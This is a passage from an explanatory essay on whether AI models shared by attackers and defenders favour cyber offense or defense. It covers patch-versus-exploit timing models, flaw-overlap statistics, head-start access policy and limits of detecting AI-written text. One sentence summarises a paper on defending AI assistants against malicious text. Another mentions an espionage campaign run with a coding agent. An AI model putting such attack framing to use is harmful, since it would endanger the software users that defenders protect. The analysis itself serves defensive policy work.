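| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

When both sides have the same model, the defender finishes first on average with GPT-4o, and the attacker does with Mythos Preview. The differences in the middle rows are too small to mean much. Even GPT-4o's result is uncertain, because the attacker would finish first if the chance of building an exploit were 0.06, which is within the spread of the estimates. The attacker's lead with Mythos Preview is more certain, because it would remain if that chance fell from 0.26 to 0.18, the lower end of its spread.

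Landolt and colleagues attribute the defender's disadvantage to its longer list of steps. This explains how the defender can be behind with Mythos Preview even though it is more likely to succeed at writing and testing patches than the attacker is at building exploits. But the list was just as long with GPT-4o, so it doesn't explain most of the change since then. Between the two models, the estimated chance of building an exploit rose 6.5-fold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rose 3.4-fold and 3.1-fold. If every chance had risen 4.4-fold, as the chance of detecting a flaw did, the two sides would finish almost together, with the defender slightly ahead. So the defender fell behind mainly because the newer model improved more at attack than at repair, and a future model could improve more at repair.

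In the game, no model speeds up installation. It takes nine weeks, which is about a fifth of the defender's total time with GPT-4o and almost half with Mythos Preview.

When Landolt and colleagues solve the whole game, giving both sides a better model raises the frequency of attacks, from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. But the defender's welfare barely changes, going from −13.79 to −13.22. Welfare here is the damage suffered plus a small penalty for each action, counted as a negative number. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

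This partly supports the view that equal access cancels out. Attackers strike more often, but the average attack does less damage because patches also arrive sooner. Welfare improves slightly, by 0.57, but that isn't evidence that defenders benefit more than attackers. Each action the defender takes lowers welfare by 0.05, or up to 2.4 over 48 weeks, and a faster defender needs fewer actions. Taking fewer actions could explain all of the improvement, so the damage itself may have risen or fallen a little.

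A gap between the two sides' models makes a much bigger difference. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, welfare rises to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26.

### How far to trust the numbers

The probabilities are the weakest part, because nobody measured them. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and asked each to turn benchmark results into weekly chances of success. Five characters played by one model may well share its mistakes. When the researchers varied the probabilities within the panel's spread, a pre-release was still the best option in 80 to 95% of cases, but that test can't detect an error all five share.

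The game is also very small, with at most three flaws, so both sides are always working on the same few problems, whereas in a large program they might find different ones. It also can't show what happens when defenders have found nearly all the flaws. And one action a week is slow for AI agents, which can make many attempts in parallel.

Some of the game's simplifications favor the defender. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got and use that to choose which flaw to fix, which real defenders usually can't do. The game also assumes that everyone has installed the patch after nine weeks, but that figure comes from an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. Another simplification exaggerates the harm, because the attacker cares only about damage and not about the cost of an attack.

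A head start predictably helps in this game, as it does in the Tullock contest. The game is more useful for showing which steps matter. Of the abilities that AI changes, writing and testing patches had the most influence on the defender's welfare, and deriving exploits from patches had the least. If patches reached everyone in a little over two weeks, attackers would stop using them as a shortcut to exploits.

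### Giving defenders a head start

This argument leads to a policy of differential access, which means deciding who gets a model's security abilities, and when, to favor defenders. The policy covers more than giving defenders a model before its general release. For low-risk abilities, it can mean open access and active help for defenders who would otherwise not use them. For riskier ones, a developer might let vetted researchers write exploits while it monitors their work. The developer would limit the most dangerous abilities to a few users and would favor defenders whose work protects many others, such as the makers of widely used software.

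Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which would improve welfare by 3.48 compared with a public release. An embargo doesn't help, because it leaves the two sides level and still costs the company something. The 24 weeks isn't a recommendation for a real company, because there is no public data on what a delay costs and the researchers tried a range of values instead. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start falls to 12 weeks.

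The game also has only one AI company. In reality, others may publish a similar model before the head start ends. AISI put the lag between closed and open models at 4 to 7 months, and 168 days, or about five and a half months, falls within that range.

The main objection is that giving defenders a head start leaves many of them out. The game has a single defender, who gets the new model at once, while a real developer has to choose among millions. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) finds that the project helped participating firms but created an asymmetry in software security between firms in different countries. Safety filters can also leave defenders out, as happened when closed models' filters blocked Hugging Face's investigation.

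Access can also disappear. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. They recommend that countries without a leading AI company negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a backup.

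How much harm exclusion does depends on whether it also applies to attackers. The average waits from Landolt and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea, if whoever lacks Mythos Preview uses Opus 4.6:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks to an exploit | Weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 7 | 10 |
| Neither side | 12 | 13 |
| Only the defender | 12 | 10 |
| Only the attacker | 7 | 13 |

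A defender without the new model isn't much worse off if attackers don't have it either. But if a gang steals the model or gets an equivalent one elsewhere, the defender is six weeks behind, instead of three under equal access.

A developer or government could help more defenders by running the model and offering simulated attacks as a service. A hospital could then learn where its weak points are without access to the model, but its staff would still have to fix them.

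## The case that defenders gain more once the model is good enough

Optimists about a shared model mainly argue that defenders will reach saturation, the point at which they have found nearly all the openings, so more searching helps attackers little. On this view, attackers may well gain from the models of the next few years and still lose in the end. The game that Landolt and colleagues built is too small to test this argument.

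### Counting what the defender missed

Garfinkel and Dafoe put the argument into a formula. A program contains N flaws. The attacker puts effort A into looking for them and the defender puts in effort D, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Neither can find more than N flaws, so the attacker finds the smaller of N and A, written min(N, A), and the defender finds min(N, D).

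A flaw the attacker has found is a zero-day only if the defender missed it. If the two sides search independently, the attacker's flaws are no more and no less likely than any others to have escaped the defender, and that chance is (N − min(N, D))/N. Multiplying the attacker's finds by it gives

expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

Here is the result for a program with 100 flaws and two sides that search equally hard:

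| Flaws each side finds | Share of the attacker's finds that the defender missed | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

A better shared model raises A and D together, which moves both sides down the table. The number of zero-days rises until each side finds half the flaws, and then it falls, so the same improvement can have opposite effects. If a new model finds five times as many flaws, the number of zero-days rises from 9 to 25 when each side previously found 10 flaws, but falls from 16 to none when each side previously found 20.

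The middle column falls from each row to the next. Even in the rows where the number of zero-days rises, each flaw an attacker finds is less likely to be usable than before, but the attacker finds so many more flaws that the total still grows. Over that period, a defender could truthfully report catching a larger share of flaws every year while the number of zero-days increased.

Resources matter less here than in the Tullock contest. If the attacker always finds twice as many flaws as the defender, until it has found them all, the number of zero-days peaks at 50 instead of 25. It still drops to zero once the defender has found every flaw.

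### When the pattern holds

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee this rise and fall in any kind of conflict. First, a defender who fully covers an opening must be able to stop nearly every attack through it. Second, with enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every opening. Third, at some lower level of investment, there must be gaps the attacker can get through. Fourth, the whole attack must fail if it fails at every opening, but success at even one must be worth something to the attacker.

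Their example of missiles fired at a warship probably doesn't meet the requirement that defenders can cover everything. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target and every missile that gets past hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce 2 hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20. Growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors would get in each other's way if the defender tried to fill the sky with them. Software is more promising for defenders, because removing a flaw stops every later attempt to use it.

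The formula also rests on simplifying assumptions, including that finding the last flaw takes no more effort than finding the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the basic pattern holds without this assumption, though saturation can take much more effort. If searches keep turning up flaws that the searcher already knows, 100 units of effort find only about 63 of the 100 flaws. When the attacker and defender each put in 100 units, 23 zero-days remain instead of none. With 300 units each, about 5 remain.

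The result depends more on three other assumptions: that the supply of flaws is finite, that nobody adds new ones, and that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't state the last one explicitly, but the formula depends on it.

Suppose defenders fix only a quarter of the flaws they find. When both sides find 90 of the 100 flaws, the attacker can use about 70 of them, compared with 9 if defenders fix everything they find. When both sides find all 100, the attacker can use 75. The number of flaws the attacker can use therefore never falls as the shared AI model improves. A better shared model eventually starts to help defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find.

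A quarter is a realistic figure for some software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and software flaws, compared programs that report flaws to the people who maintain the code. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 AI-found flaws that Anthropic reported after an outside firm had reviewed them, and 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly. Many of those reports were recent, and reports sent in bulk had low fix rates even before AI. Programs that sent fewer, carefully selected reports had fix rates of 58 to 94%.

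Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the problem is worst in open-source software, where AI can multiply the reports but not the maintainers' time or money. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer Greg Dahlman similarly said that AI has reduced the effort of finding flaws much more than the effort of fixing them. Companies that scan their own code are in a better position. Lbath and colleagues cite three that shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. So the optimists' model fits a company with its own security team much better than a volunteer project, even before counting the time users take to install a patch.

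### Two searchers with one model

The formula assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. That is an odd assumption when both use the same model, which may lead them to the same flaws. What matters then is overlap, the share of one side's discoveries that the other side also makes:

zero-days = attacker's finds × (1 − overlap)

When both sides independently find 10 flaws out of 100, the expected overlap is 10%, which leaves 9 zero-days. If they find the same 10, no zero-days remain, although 90 flaws are still in the program. With complete overlap, equally matched sides would avoid the bad stretch in the middle of the table, and defenders wouldn't have to find every flaw to be safe from attackers who use the same model.

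For a long time the evidence suggested that attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws as defenders, as Eric Rescorla argued in 2005. If so, Garfinkel and Dafoe write, defenders' searches do little to deprive attackers of zero-days, and more searching by both sides strongly favors attackers. Their own formula gives the same result when flaws are very numerous. If a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 10, the two lists will share a flaw only about one time in a hundred.

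Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. If the holders and everyone else searched independently, everyone else was finding only about 6% of the flaws in a year. That is an earlier stage of searching than the first row of the table, where more searching helps attackers.

Both studies date from when people found flaws by hand or with simpler tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimized tools might overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, and that this could conceivably cancel the attackers' early gain.

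### What happened on the Linux security list

The people who handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, began to see this in 2026. Willy Tarreau, a developer whom Willison quotes, said their list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to 5 to 10 a day, most of them correct. He said that different people now reported the same flaw every day, which had "never happened before". In May the project's leader, Linus Torvalds, complained of "enormous duplication" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. The Linux kernel documentation's *security bugs* now requires anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, "often on the same day".

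Part of the rise in duplicate reports is unrelated to shared tools, because duplicates grow much faster than reports do. Two or three reports a week is about 10 a month, which gives 45 pairs that could match. Five to 10 a day is about 200 a month, which gives 19,900 pairs. If everyone drew flaws at random from a pool of 10,000, matching pairs would go from about one every 18 years to about two a month, with no change in how people search.

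But daily duplicates, or about 30 a month, are more than that. Either the pool contains only about 700 flaws, few enough to produce that many duplicates by chance, or the tools are steering people toward the same ones. These figures are rough, but both explanations are good for defenders. A small pool would run out fairly soon, and tools that steer people toward the same flaws would also lead an attacker to ones that somebody has already reported.

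High overlap also has a downside for defenders, because it makes secrecy less useful. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026. Attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

### Measuring overlap

A count of duplicates leaves out an unknown number of flaws that people found and kept to themselves, so an experiment can estimate the overlap more closely. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 flaws that an AI system had found in eight open-source projects and had ten small, cheap models look for them again, four times each with the same instructions. On average, one search by a model found 68% of the flaws its four searches found in total.

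This puts a lower limit on the overlap. If the four searches found 100 flaws in total, two that found 68 each must have at least 36 in common, or 53% of what each found. Independent searches would have shared less, because an average search found a little over a third of the 95 flaws and so would have matched only about a third of another search's finds by chance.

One search by each of four leading models found 68 of the 95 flaws, only slightly more than the 65 that the best model found in four searches. All ten models together found 85.

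These figures probably overstate the overlap between a real attacker and a real defender. The researchers told the models which files to examine, whereas two people searching millions of lines of code may never look at the same file. An AI system had also already found all 95 flaws. That system belongs to AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools and employs the researchers.

An earlier test from AISLE, which attracted more attention, has the same limitation in a stronger form. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview and gave the relevant code to small, inexpensive models, most of them open. All eight recognized a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results were mixed on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, where one small model worked out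 the whole problem and another called the code "robust".

Recognizing a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program. Some of the models also reported the FreeBSD flaw after it had been fixed. When Fort showed six of them the repaired code three times each, only one correctly judged it safe every time. In *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep describes giving models the whole FreeBSD file. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 eventually named the right function in seven of eight attempts, GPT-5.4 in two, and the best open model in one.

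AISLE then ran small models over an entire codebase without pointing them to the right function. Its *System Over Model* reports that they found the flaw repeatedly. An outside tester, clearbluejar, tried this with two open models on about 50 files in *System Over Model, Tested*. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first. One found it on a second run, but among many false alarms.

Different models seem to find few of the same harder flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models received the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. AISLE's list of FreeBSD security notices also suggests low overlap. The notices credit AISLE and Anthropic with finding different flaws, though a notice may not name everyone who found a flaw.

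So attackers and defenders who use the same model will probably find many of the same easy flaws, but fewer of the same hard ones. That would hurt amateur attackers, who depend on the flaws the model finds easily, more than a patient intelligence service.

### How attackers can avoid the defender's flaws

Two users of the same model can give it different instructions. One might ask it to check how a program handles passwords, while the other asks about damaged image files. An attacker has good reason to search where defenders don't, since defenders will soon fix the flaws that everyone finds. Defenders can respond by searching in many ways and with several models, which helps them find a larger share of the flaws the attacker finds.

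The balance also depends on each side's budget. Suppose the model finds flaws in the same order for everyone, from the easiest to the hardest. Whoever searches longer then finds everything the other side found and more. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the number of zero-days is A − D, or zero if the defender searches at least as long. For example, if the attacker finds 30 flaws and the defender finds 10, 20 zero-days remain. This fits Zuckerberg's prediction about defenders with more compute, and it doesn't require the defender to find every flaw. The argument fails when the attacker has the larger budget.

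Private code also reduces the overlap, but mostly in the defender's favor, because outsiders can't read it. Lbath and colleagues found that public records of flaws that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while records from third parties, such as outside researchers, rose 1.6-fold. They infer that code owners have gained the most from AI so far.

### Firefox and the finite supply of flaws

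The best-known evidence for the optimists comes from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Its security team scanned the browser with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws, then used an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 more in a single release. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that in 2025 just one such flaw in a well-defended program would have been a "red-alert". Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called 271 "an extraordinary number". Mozilla doesn't claim that attackers knew about any of the 271, so they may have been ordinary undiscovered flaws.

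Mozilla concludes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". It argues that as long as machines miss flaws that people can find, an attacker can pay an expert to spend months looking for a single one, while the defender can't afford to look that hard everywhere. If a machine can find every flaw that people can, hiring an expert no longer gives the attacker an advantage. Mozilla has found no kind of flaw that people can discover and Mythos Preview can't. It also hasn't seen a flaw that an elite human researcher would have missed, so it doesn't expect future models to find entirely new kinds. Firefox is complex, but people designed it in separate parts so that they could understand it, and Mozilla considers its defects "finite".

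Bruce Schneier, a security expert, distinguishes between flaws being sparse and being plentiful. Fixing 271 of them noticeably reduces what attackers can find if they are sparse, but hardly matters if they are plentiful. Garfinkel and Dafoe also cite his 2018 essay on whether defenders might one day find most flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear. They write that this would "decisively favor defense".

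The Firefox results don't yet show which word is right, because the 271 flaws could be most of what was there or a small part of it. The jump from 22 to 271 shows that the Opus 4.6 scan was far from finding them all, which Mozilla couldn't have known from the 22. Mozilla also had Mythos Preview before the public did, so this tested a head start more than equal access. And few organizations could set other work aside and fix everything, as Mozilla did.

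### New code brings new flaws

A finite number of flaws helps defenders little if that number keeps growing. AI writes code as well as searching it, and Andrew Lohn predicts that defenders will have more and more complex products to protect.

Suppose developers add 20 flaws a month to a program, and a monthly scan lets the defender find and fix half of those present. The number of flaws just before each scan settles at 40, because 20 arrive and 20 are fixed each month. If AI triples the amount of new code and the code is no safer, 60 flaws arrive each month and the number settles at 120. Better monthly scans alone can't bring it back to 40, because even if the defender found and fixed every flaw in each scan, 60 new ones would arrive before the next.

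Scanning code before release lets defenders check every new line before attackers do. AISLE's system already scans proposed changes to OpenSSL and curl, which many other programs rely on. If separate runs of the same model find mostly the same bugs, an attacker who later runs it on the released program will find little that the defender's scan missed.

That protection lasts until a better model arrives. The new model finds flaws that the old one missed, both in recent code and in code that had seemed clean, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox. Attackers and defenders therefore compete again to find flaws with each generation of models, and defenders have to rescan all their code. This could continue until new models stop finding more than old ones did. Mozilla also acknowledges in a footnote that AI may produce programs that no human can understand, and that flaws in them could become more complex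 faster than the tools for finding them improve.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a related result about attacks on AI systems themselves, such as assistants that people try to trick with malicious text. If the number of possible attacks is fixed, defenders who keep finding attacks and repairing the weaknesses they exploit will eventually stop them all. If the number grows forever, defenders can eventually stop any particular attack, but there may always be another that still works.

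The same paper shows how much faster defenders can work if each repair stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks and each test finds one at random, possibly one found before. If each repair stops only the attack found, stopping all 100 takes 519 tests on average, because most of the later tests find nothing new. If the attacks fall into 10 families of 10 and each repair stops a whole family, it takes an average of 29 tests. The repairs must also last, since a later change to the system could undo them.

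In ordinary software, the best example is memory-safe programming languages, which rule out a common class of memory errors. Lbath and colleagues cite figures from Android, where such errors fell from 76% of the platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. That evidence concerns new code. Mozilla uses Rust, a memory-safe language, but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older code, and Rust doesn't prevent every kind of flaw. AI has so far translated programs of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust. If it could translate millions of lines, the benefit would go almost entirely to defenders, because an attacker has no use for a tool that makes somebody else's program safer. Mathematical proofs that code lacks certain errors would have a similar effect.

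### Signs of saturation

The public records for 2026 don't suggest that defenders are nearing saturation. If they were, serious flaws would be harder to find, and most of the flaws found would be in recent code. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new records of flaws from January to October, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in the latest months. Where the age of the code was known, people reported serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. The researchers see "no sign of exhaustion so far".

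This fits the early rows of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table, but it can't show which row software has reached. The records don't include how much searching people did, and the number of flaws found each month can keep rising until few are left. Outside the Linux kernel, the age of the code is known for only 2 to 3% of records. Older studies also disagree about whether flaws run out. Rescorla found no clear sign of it in mature software, while Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found in 2006 that fewer flaws were turning up in OpenBSD after years of audits.

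Repeated scans of one program would be more informative. A team would scan the program, fix the flaws it found, and scan again with the same model and budget, counting serious flaws in old and new code separately. A falling count in the old code would show that fewer flaws remained that the model could find. The team would then have to scan with a newer model to learn whether many remained that the first model had missed.

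It would also help to measure the overlap between the flaws found by people who search as real attackers and defenders do, with their own instructions and budgets and without being told where to look. This would also give an estimate of the total number of flaws. If one search finds 50 flaws and another finds 40, with 20 in common, the second search found 40% of the first one's flaws. If the searches were independent, it probably found about 40% of all flaws, which would make the total about 100.

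That estimate of the total number of flaws would be too low if both sides used the same model. If the two searches had shared 36 flaws because they used one model, the same calculation would give a total of only 56. High overlap protects a defender from attackers who use the same model, but it can make a program look nearly free of flaws when a different model would find many more.

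## How the answer changes with the task

Most of the evidence so far concerns software flaws, which defenders can remove for good once they find them. Many other threats, such as a forged letter or an attack on a crowd, have no such permanent fix. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the same AI system can favor offense in one application and defense in another. If so, who gains from a shared model depends on the task.

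In 2025, one economist sketched a way to sort contests between attackers and defenders by what the defender has to do. The sketch has four cases, and in each both sides share a model that keeps improving.

| What the defender does | Example | Who gains as the model improves |
|---|---|---|
| Finds openings and closes them | Fixing flaws in a program | Defender |
| Finds openings but can only watch them | Guarding the ways into a stadium | Attacker |
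| Inspects an item for a property of the item itself | Checking photos for nudity | Defender |
| Infers an outside fact from an item's appearance | Deciding whether a student wrote an essay | Attacker |

### Closing openings and watching them

Defenders who close openings gain because the openings run out, as in the saturation argument. Watching an opening doesn't bring the same gain, because the opening remains and needs a guard for as long as anyone might use it. Finding more openings gives defenders more to guard without giving them more guards.

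Suppose a stadium has 20 guards, and both the guards and a group of gatecrashers know of 25 entrances, so five are unguarded. Both sides then use the same AI model to analyze the building plans, which brings the number of known entrances to 100. The guards can still cover only 20, leaving 80 unguarded. If the gatecrashers pick an entrance without knowing where the guards are, their chance of finding it unguarded rises from 20% to 80%. If the owner could instead brick up each entrance as soon as it was found, the same model would have helped leave the gatecrashers no way in.

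This assumes that the model doesn't help the guards. That may be true of people at doors, but it's less plausible for software that reads security logs. If the model multiplied the guards by five, there would be one for each of the 100 entrances. So when the task is watching, a shared model favors attackers only if the number of known openings grows faster than the number the defender can watch.

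The balance also depends on how many places the defender has to protect and what information the defenses there share. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a defender who spreads AI over several "surfaces", meaning places where an attack could come in. Suppose an attacker without AI succeeds half the time against ordinary defenses. In this model, the chance of a break-in on a surface is then 1/(2 + x), where x is the strength of the AI defense there. A defense of strength 8 lowers that chance to 10% if it protects a single surface, but only to 48% on each surface if it is divided evenly among 80.

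That happens if the defender learns nothing about the other surfaces from an alarm on one. If every lesson applies everywhere, the chance stays at 10% however many surfaces there are. But many of the useful lessons come from attacks on other organizations, and Bono expects each organization to invest too little in sharing them, since most of the benefit goes to others. Sharing also can't stop a hacked supplier from passing malicious code to its customers, though it can help them notice when the attacker starts to use that code.

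### Judging content and judging origin

A moderator who checks photos for nudity can tell from the photo whether it breaks the rules. If the shared model misses 2% of forbidden photos, 20 out of every 1,000 get through. If it misses 0.1%, one does. Uploaders have the same model and can use it to look for photos it gets wrong, but there are fewer of these as the model improves. If it made no errors, only photos that follow the rules would pass.

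An item's origin is harder to check because it isn't part of the item itself. An email that claims to be from a bank is forged if someone else sent it, but a perfect copy of the bank's style contains no trace of the real sender. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains how this limits even an ideal inspector who knows exactly how likely each source is to produce each text.

For example, suppose a bank's emails are formal 60% of the time, neutral 30% and chatty 10%. A clumsy forger's are formal 10% of the time, neutral 30% and chatty 60%. If real and forged emails are equally common, the inspector does best by picking the likelier source for each style, and the errors come from the less likely one:

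lowest possible error = ½ × (10% + 30% + 10%) = 25%

Each number in the brackets is the smaller of the two sources' percentages for that style. If the forger uses the model to match the bank's habits exactly, the numbers become 60%, 30% and 10%, and the inspector's error rises to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A better model doesn't help the inspector, because the email contains no other evidence.

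Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that even the best possible detector gets worse as AI text becomes more like human text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) counters that a detector can use many samples. Suppose a habit appears in 60% of AI messages and 40% of human ones. With one message, the best guess is wrong 40% of the time. With 101 independent messages from the same source, judging by whether most of them show the habit is wrong only about 2% of the time. More samples help as long as some difference remains, so a fake account that posts all day is easier to catch than a forger who sends one email.

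So far the best detectors of AI text have done better than the economist expected. The economist had guessed that AI would favor students who cheat on essays. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on research by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, reports near-zero error rates for Pangram, a commercial detector. Open-source detectors, however, misclassified up to 78% of human text. Epoch AI also found few false alarms when it ran detectors on 495 passages written by people. According to The Decoder, the three detectors missed at most 0.7% of plain AI text but did much worse when the AI had samples of an author's writing to imitate.

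I'd expect that drop from Schnell's argument: 

the detectors work because a chatbot's usual style differs from most people's, and imitation removes some of the difference. The tests also don't involve equal access, since a student uses a chatbot and a teacher uses a specialized detector.

Appearance can also mislead in the other direction, because AI editing can make text look more human to detectors. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors checked 91 essays written by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, that figure fell to 12%.

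Content moderators face the same divide. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* reports that AI does relatively well when it can judge an image or text without outside facts, and far worse on misinformation and identity checks, which require them.

### Real tasks mix the cases

A defender can fix a software flaw, but remains exposed until the patch is in place. Until then, a hospital that knows about the flaw can only watch for intruders. A better shared model may therefore hurt the hospital this month, by revealing more flaws than its staff can handle, but help it next year, after the patches are in place.

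Detecting phishing depends on both what a message contains and who sent it. A filter can check whether a link leads to a page that steals passwords, but it may have to guess whether the sender is really the bank. The economist's list of applications counts email spam with a link as a win for offense, even though a filter can inspect the link. That list isn't strong evidence, because the economist calls the theory "very loose" and gives the verdicts in a column headed "Guess at benefit", with a question mark for battle robots and a blank for watermarks.

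Defenders can also change which case they're in. A bank can sign its messages by attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. If the customer's software checks the code, a forger gains nothing by imitating the bank's prose. In Schnell's terms, the inspector then has more evidence than the text alone. A signature doesn't prove that a message is true, and a thief who steals the key can sign any message.

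A teacher can similarly ask the student to defend the essay aloud. This may not establish who wrote it, but it lets the teacher judge whether the student understands the argument, which is often what the teacher wanted to know.

### Forty-four effects and no verdict

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) declines to give a single answer even for computer security. Lohn collected nine standard arguments that cyber conflict favors offense, nine that it favors defense, and 48 claims about its general character, then considered how AI might change each one and listed 44 possible effects. Lohn calls the individual assessments preliminary, and several directly concern equal access.

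Defenders have an advantage when the task takes place on their own network. A company can run the largest version of a model that it can afford there, while an intruder has to run a small one on the victim's machines or send data to a computer elsewhere, and either could set off an alarm. Defenders lose this advantage when attackers can work on their own computers, as they can when studying open-source code.

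Defenders can also turn the criminals' own tools on a product before releasing it, and hold it back if the results are bad.

Flaws that are hard to patch favor attackers. Some hardware flaws have no easy fix, and a software workaround may slow the machine so much that its owner prefers to live with the risk. A model that finds more of these flaws gives attackers more ways in. Defenders can then only monitor for attacks or, if they can do without the machine, disconnect it.

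A widely available model also gives terrorists and amateurs abilities that only the most advanced states have had. That means more attackers, but whether more attacks succeed depends on how much the same model strengthens defenses.

Equal access could also make it harder to identify who carried out an attack. If many groups use the same model, their attacks will look more alike, and one group can tell the model to write code in another's style. The code is then weaker evidence of who wrote it, although investigators can still trace payments and servers and consider motives.

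Even on a single task, either side can have the advantage. Lohn imagines a defender's AI that blocks a million attack techniques and a weaker attacker's AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker needs only one technique that the defender missed. If the million were 99.9% of all techniques and the attacker found its thousand at random, the chance of at least one getting past would be 63%. If the defender's AI found everything the attacker's did, the chance would be zero.

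### Three questions to ask about a task

A defender can check whether finding openings leads to closing them by counting the known openings that attackers can still use. If that number rises with each new model, the defender is finding openings faster than it closes them, even if its staff are fixing more than ever.

**Does the defender check what is requested or who is asking?** An accountant who gets a call in the boss's voice asking for an urgent transfer may try to judge whether the voice is real. The company could instead require two people to approve any transfer above $10,000 to a new account. A better imitation of the boss's voice doesn't get around this rule, because the rule depends only on the amount and the account number.

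The economist's four cases mostly leave out who moves last, which can matter more than the number of openings. In the stadium with 20 guards and 25 entrances, gatecrashers who can see the guards before choosing an entrance will always get in, so revealing 75 more entrances makes no difference to them. But if the guards can see where a gatecrasher is heading and get there first, one guard can stop one gatecrasher even with 100 entrances.

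Bono assumes that attackers adapt to the defenses they face. If a defender is good at detecting attacks, attackers work on evasion, and if it is good at sorting through alerts, they flood it with more. Each unit of defense achieves less as attackers adapt. Defenders can reduce this loss by attacking their own systems first, but Bono doesn't think they can eliminate it, because they still have to make repairs safely.

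Defenders can sometimes act after the attacker has moved. Lohn points out that they can rearrange a network during an attack, so that an intruder's foothold becomes useless when it's needed, and can slow an intruder down with measures like password lockouts. Layered defenses give them more chances to respond, since an intruder has to get past each layer in turn. But Lohn became more worried about layered defenses after the espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes an op-ed in which Lohn warned that layered defense breaks down against attackers who adapt and operate at large scale.

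## What it costs each side to check the model's output

Attackers and defenders who use the same model both have to deal with its mistakes. The model may report a flaw that doesn't exist, write an exploit that doesn't work, or write a patch that breaks something else. Catching these mistakes can take one side far more work than the other.

An attacker claims that some input makes a program do what its owner doesn't want. Running the exploit once checks this. For example, a thief's script either returns a stranger's test results or doesn't. A defender who has patched the program claims that no such input remains and that nothing else broke. A single test can disprove that claim but can't prove it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes this difference in terms from logic, using "exists" for the claims made through testing and "forall" for those made through formal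 verification, which means mathematical proof about software.

Programs accept so many inputs that nobody can check a "forall" claim by trying them all. Suppose a program fails for just one value of a 64-bit number. There are about 18 quintillion possible values, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about 585,000 years to get through them. Testers do much better by starting with suspicious values, such as the largest and smallest, but the value that fails may not be among them.

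Defenders can do some checks with little effort, such as running the known exploit against the patched program and running the tests that programmers keep for ordinary uses. But a bad patch can pass both checks and still let an attacker in with a slightly different input, or break something that nobody wrote a test for.

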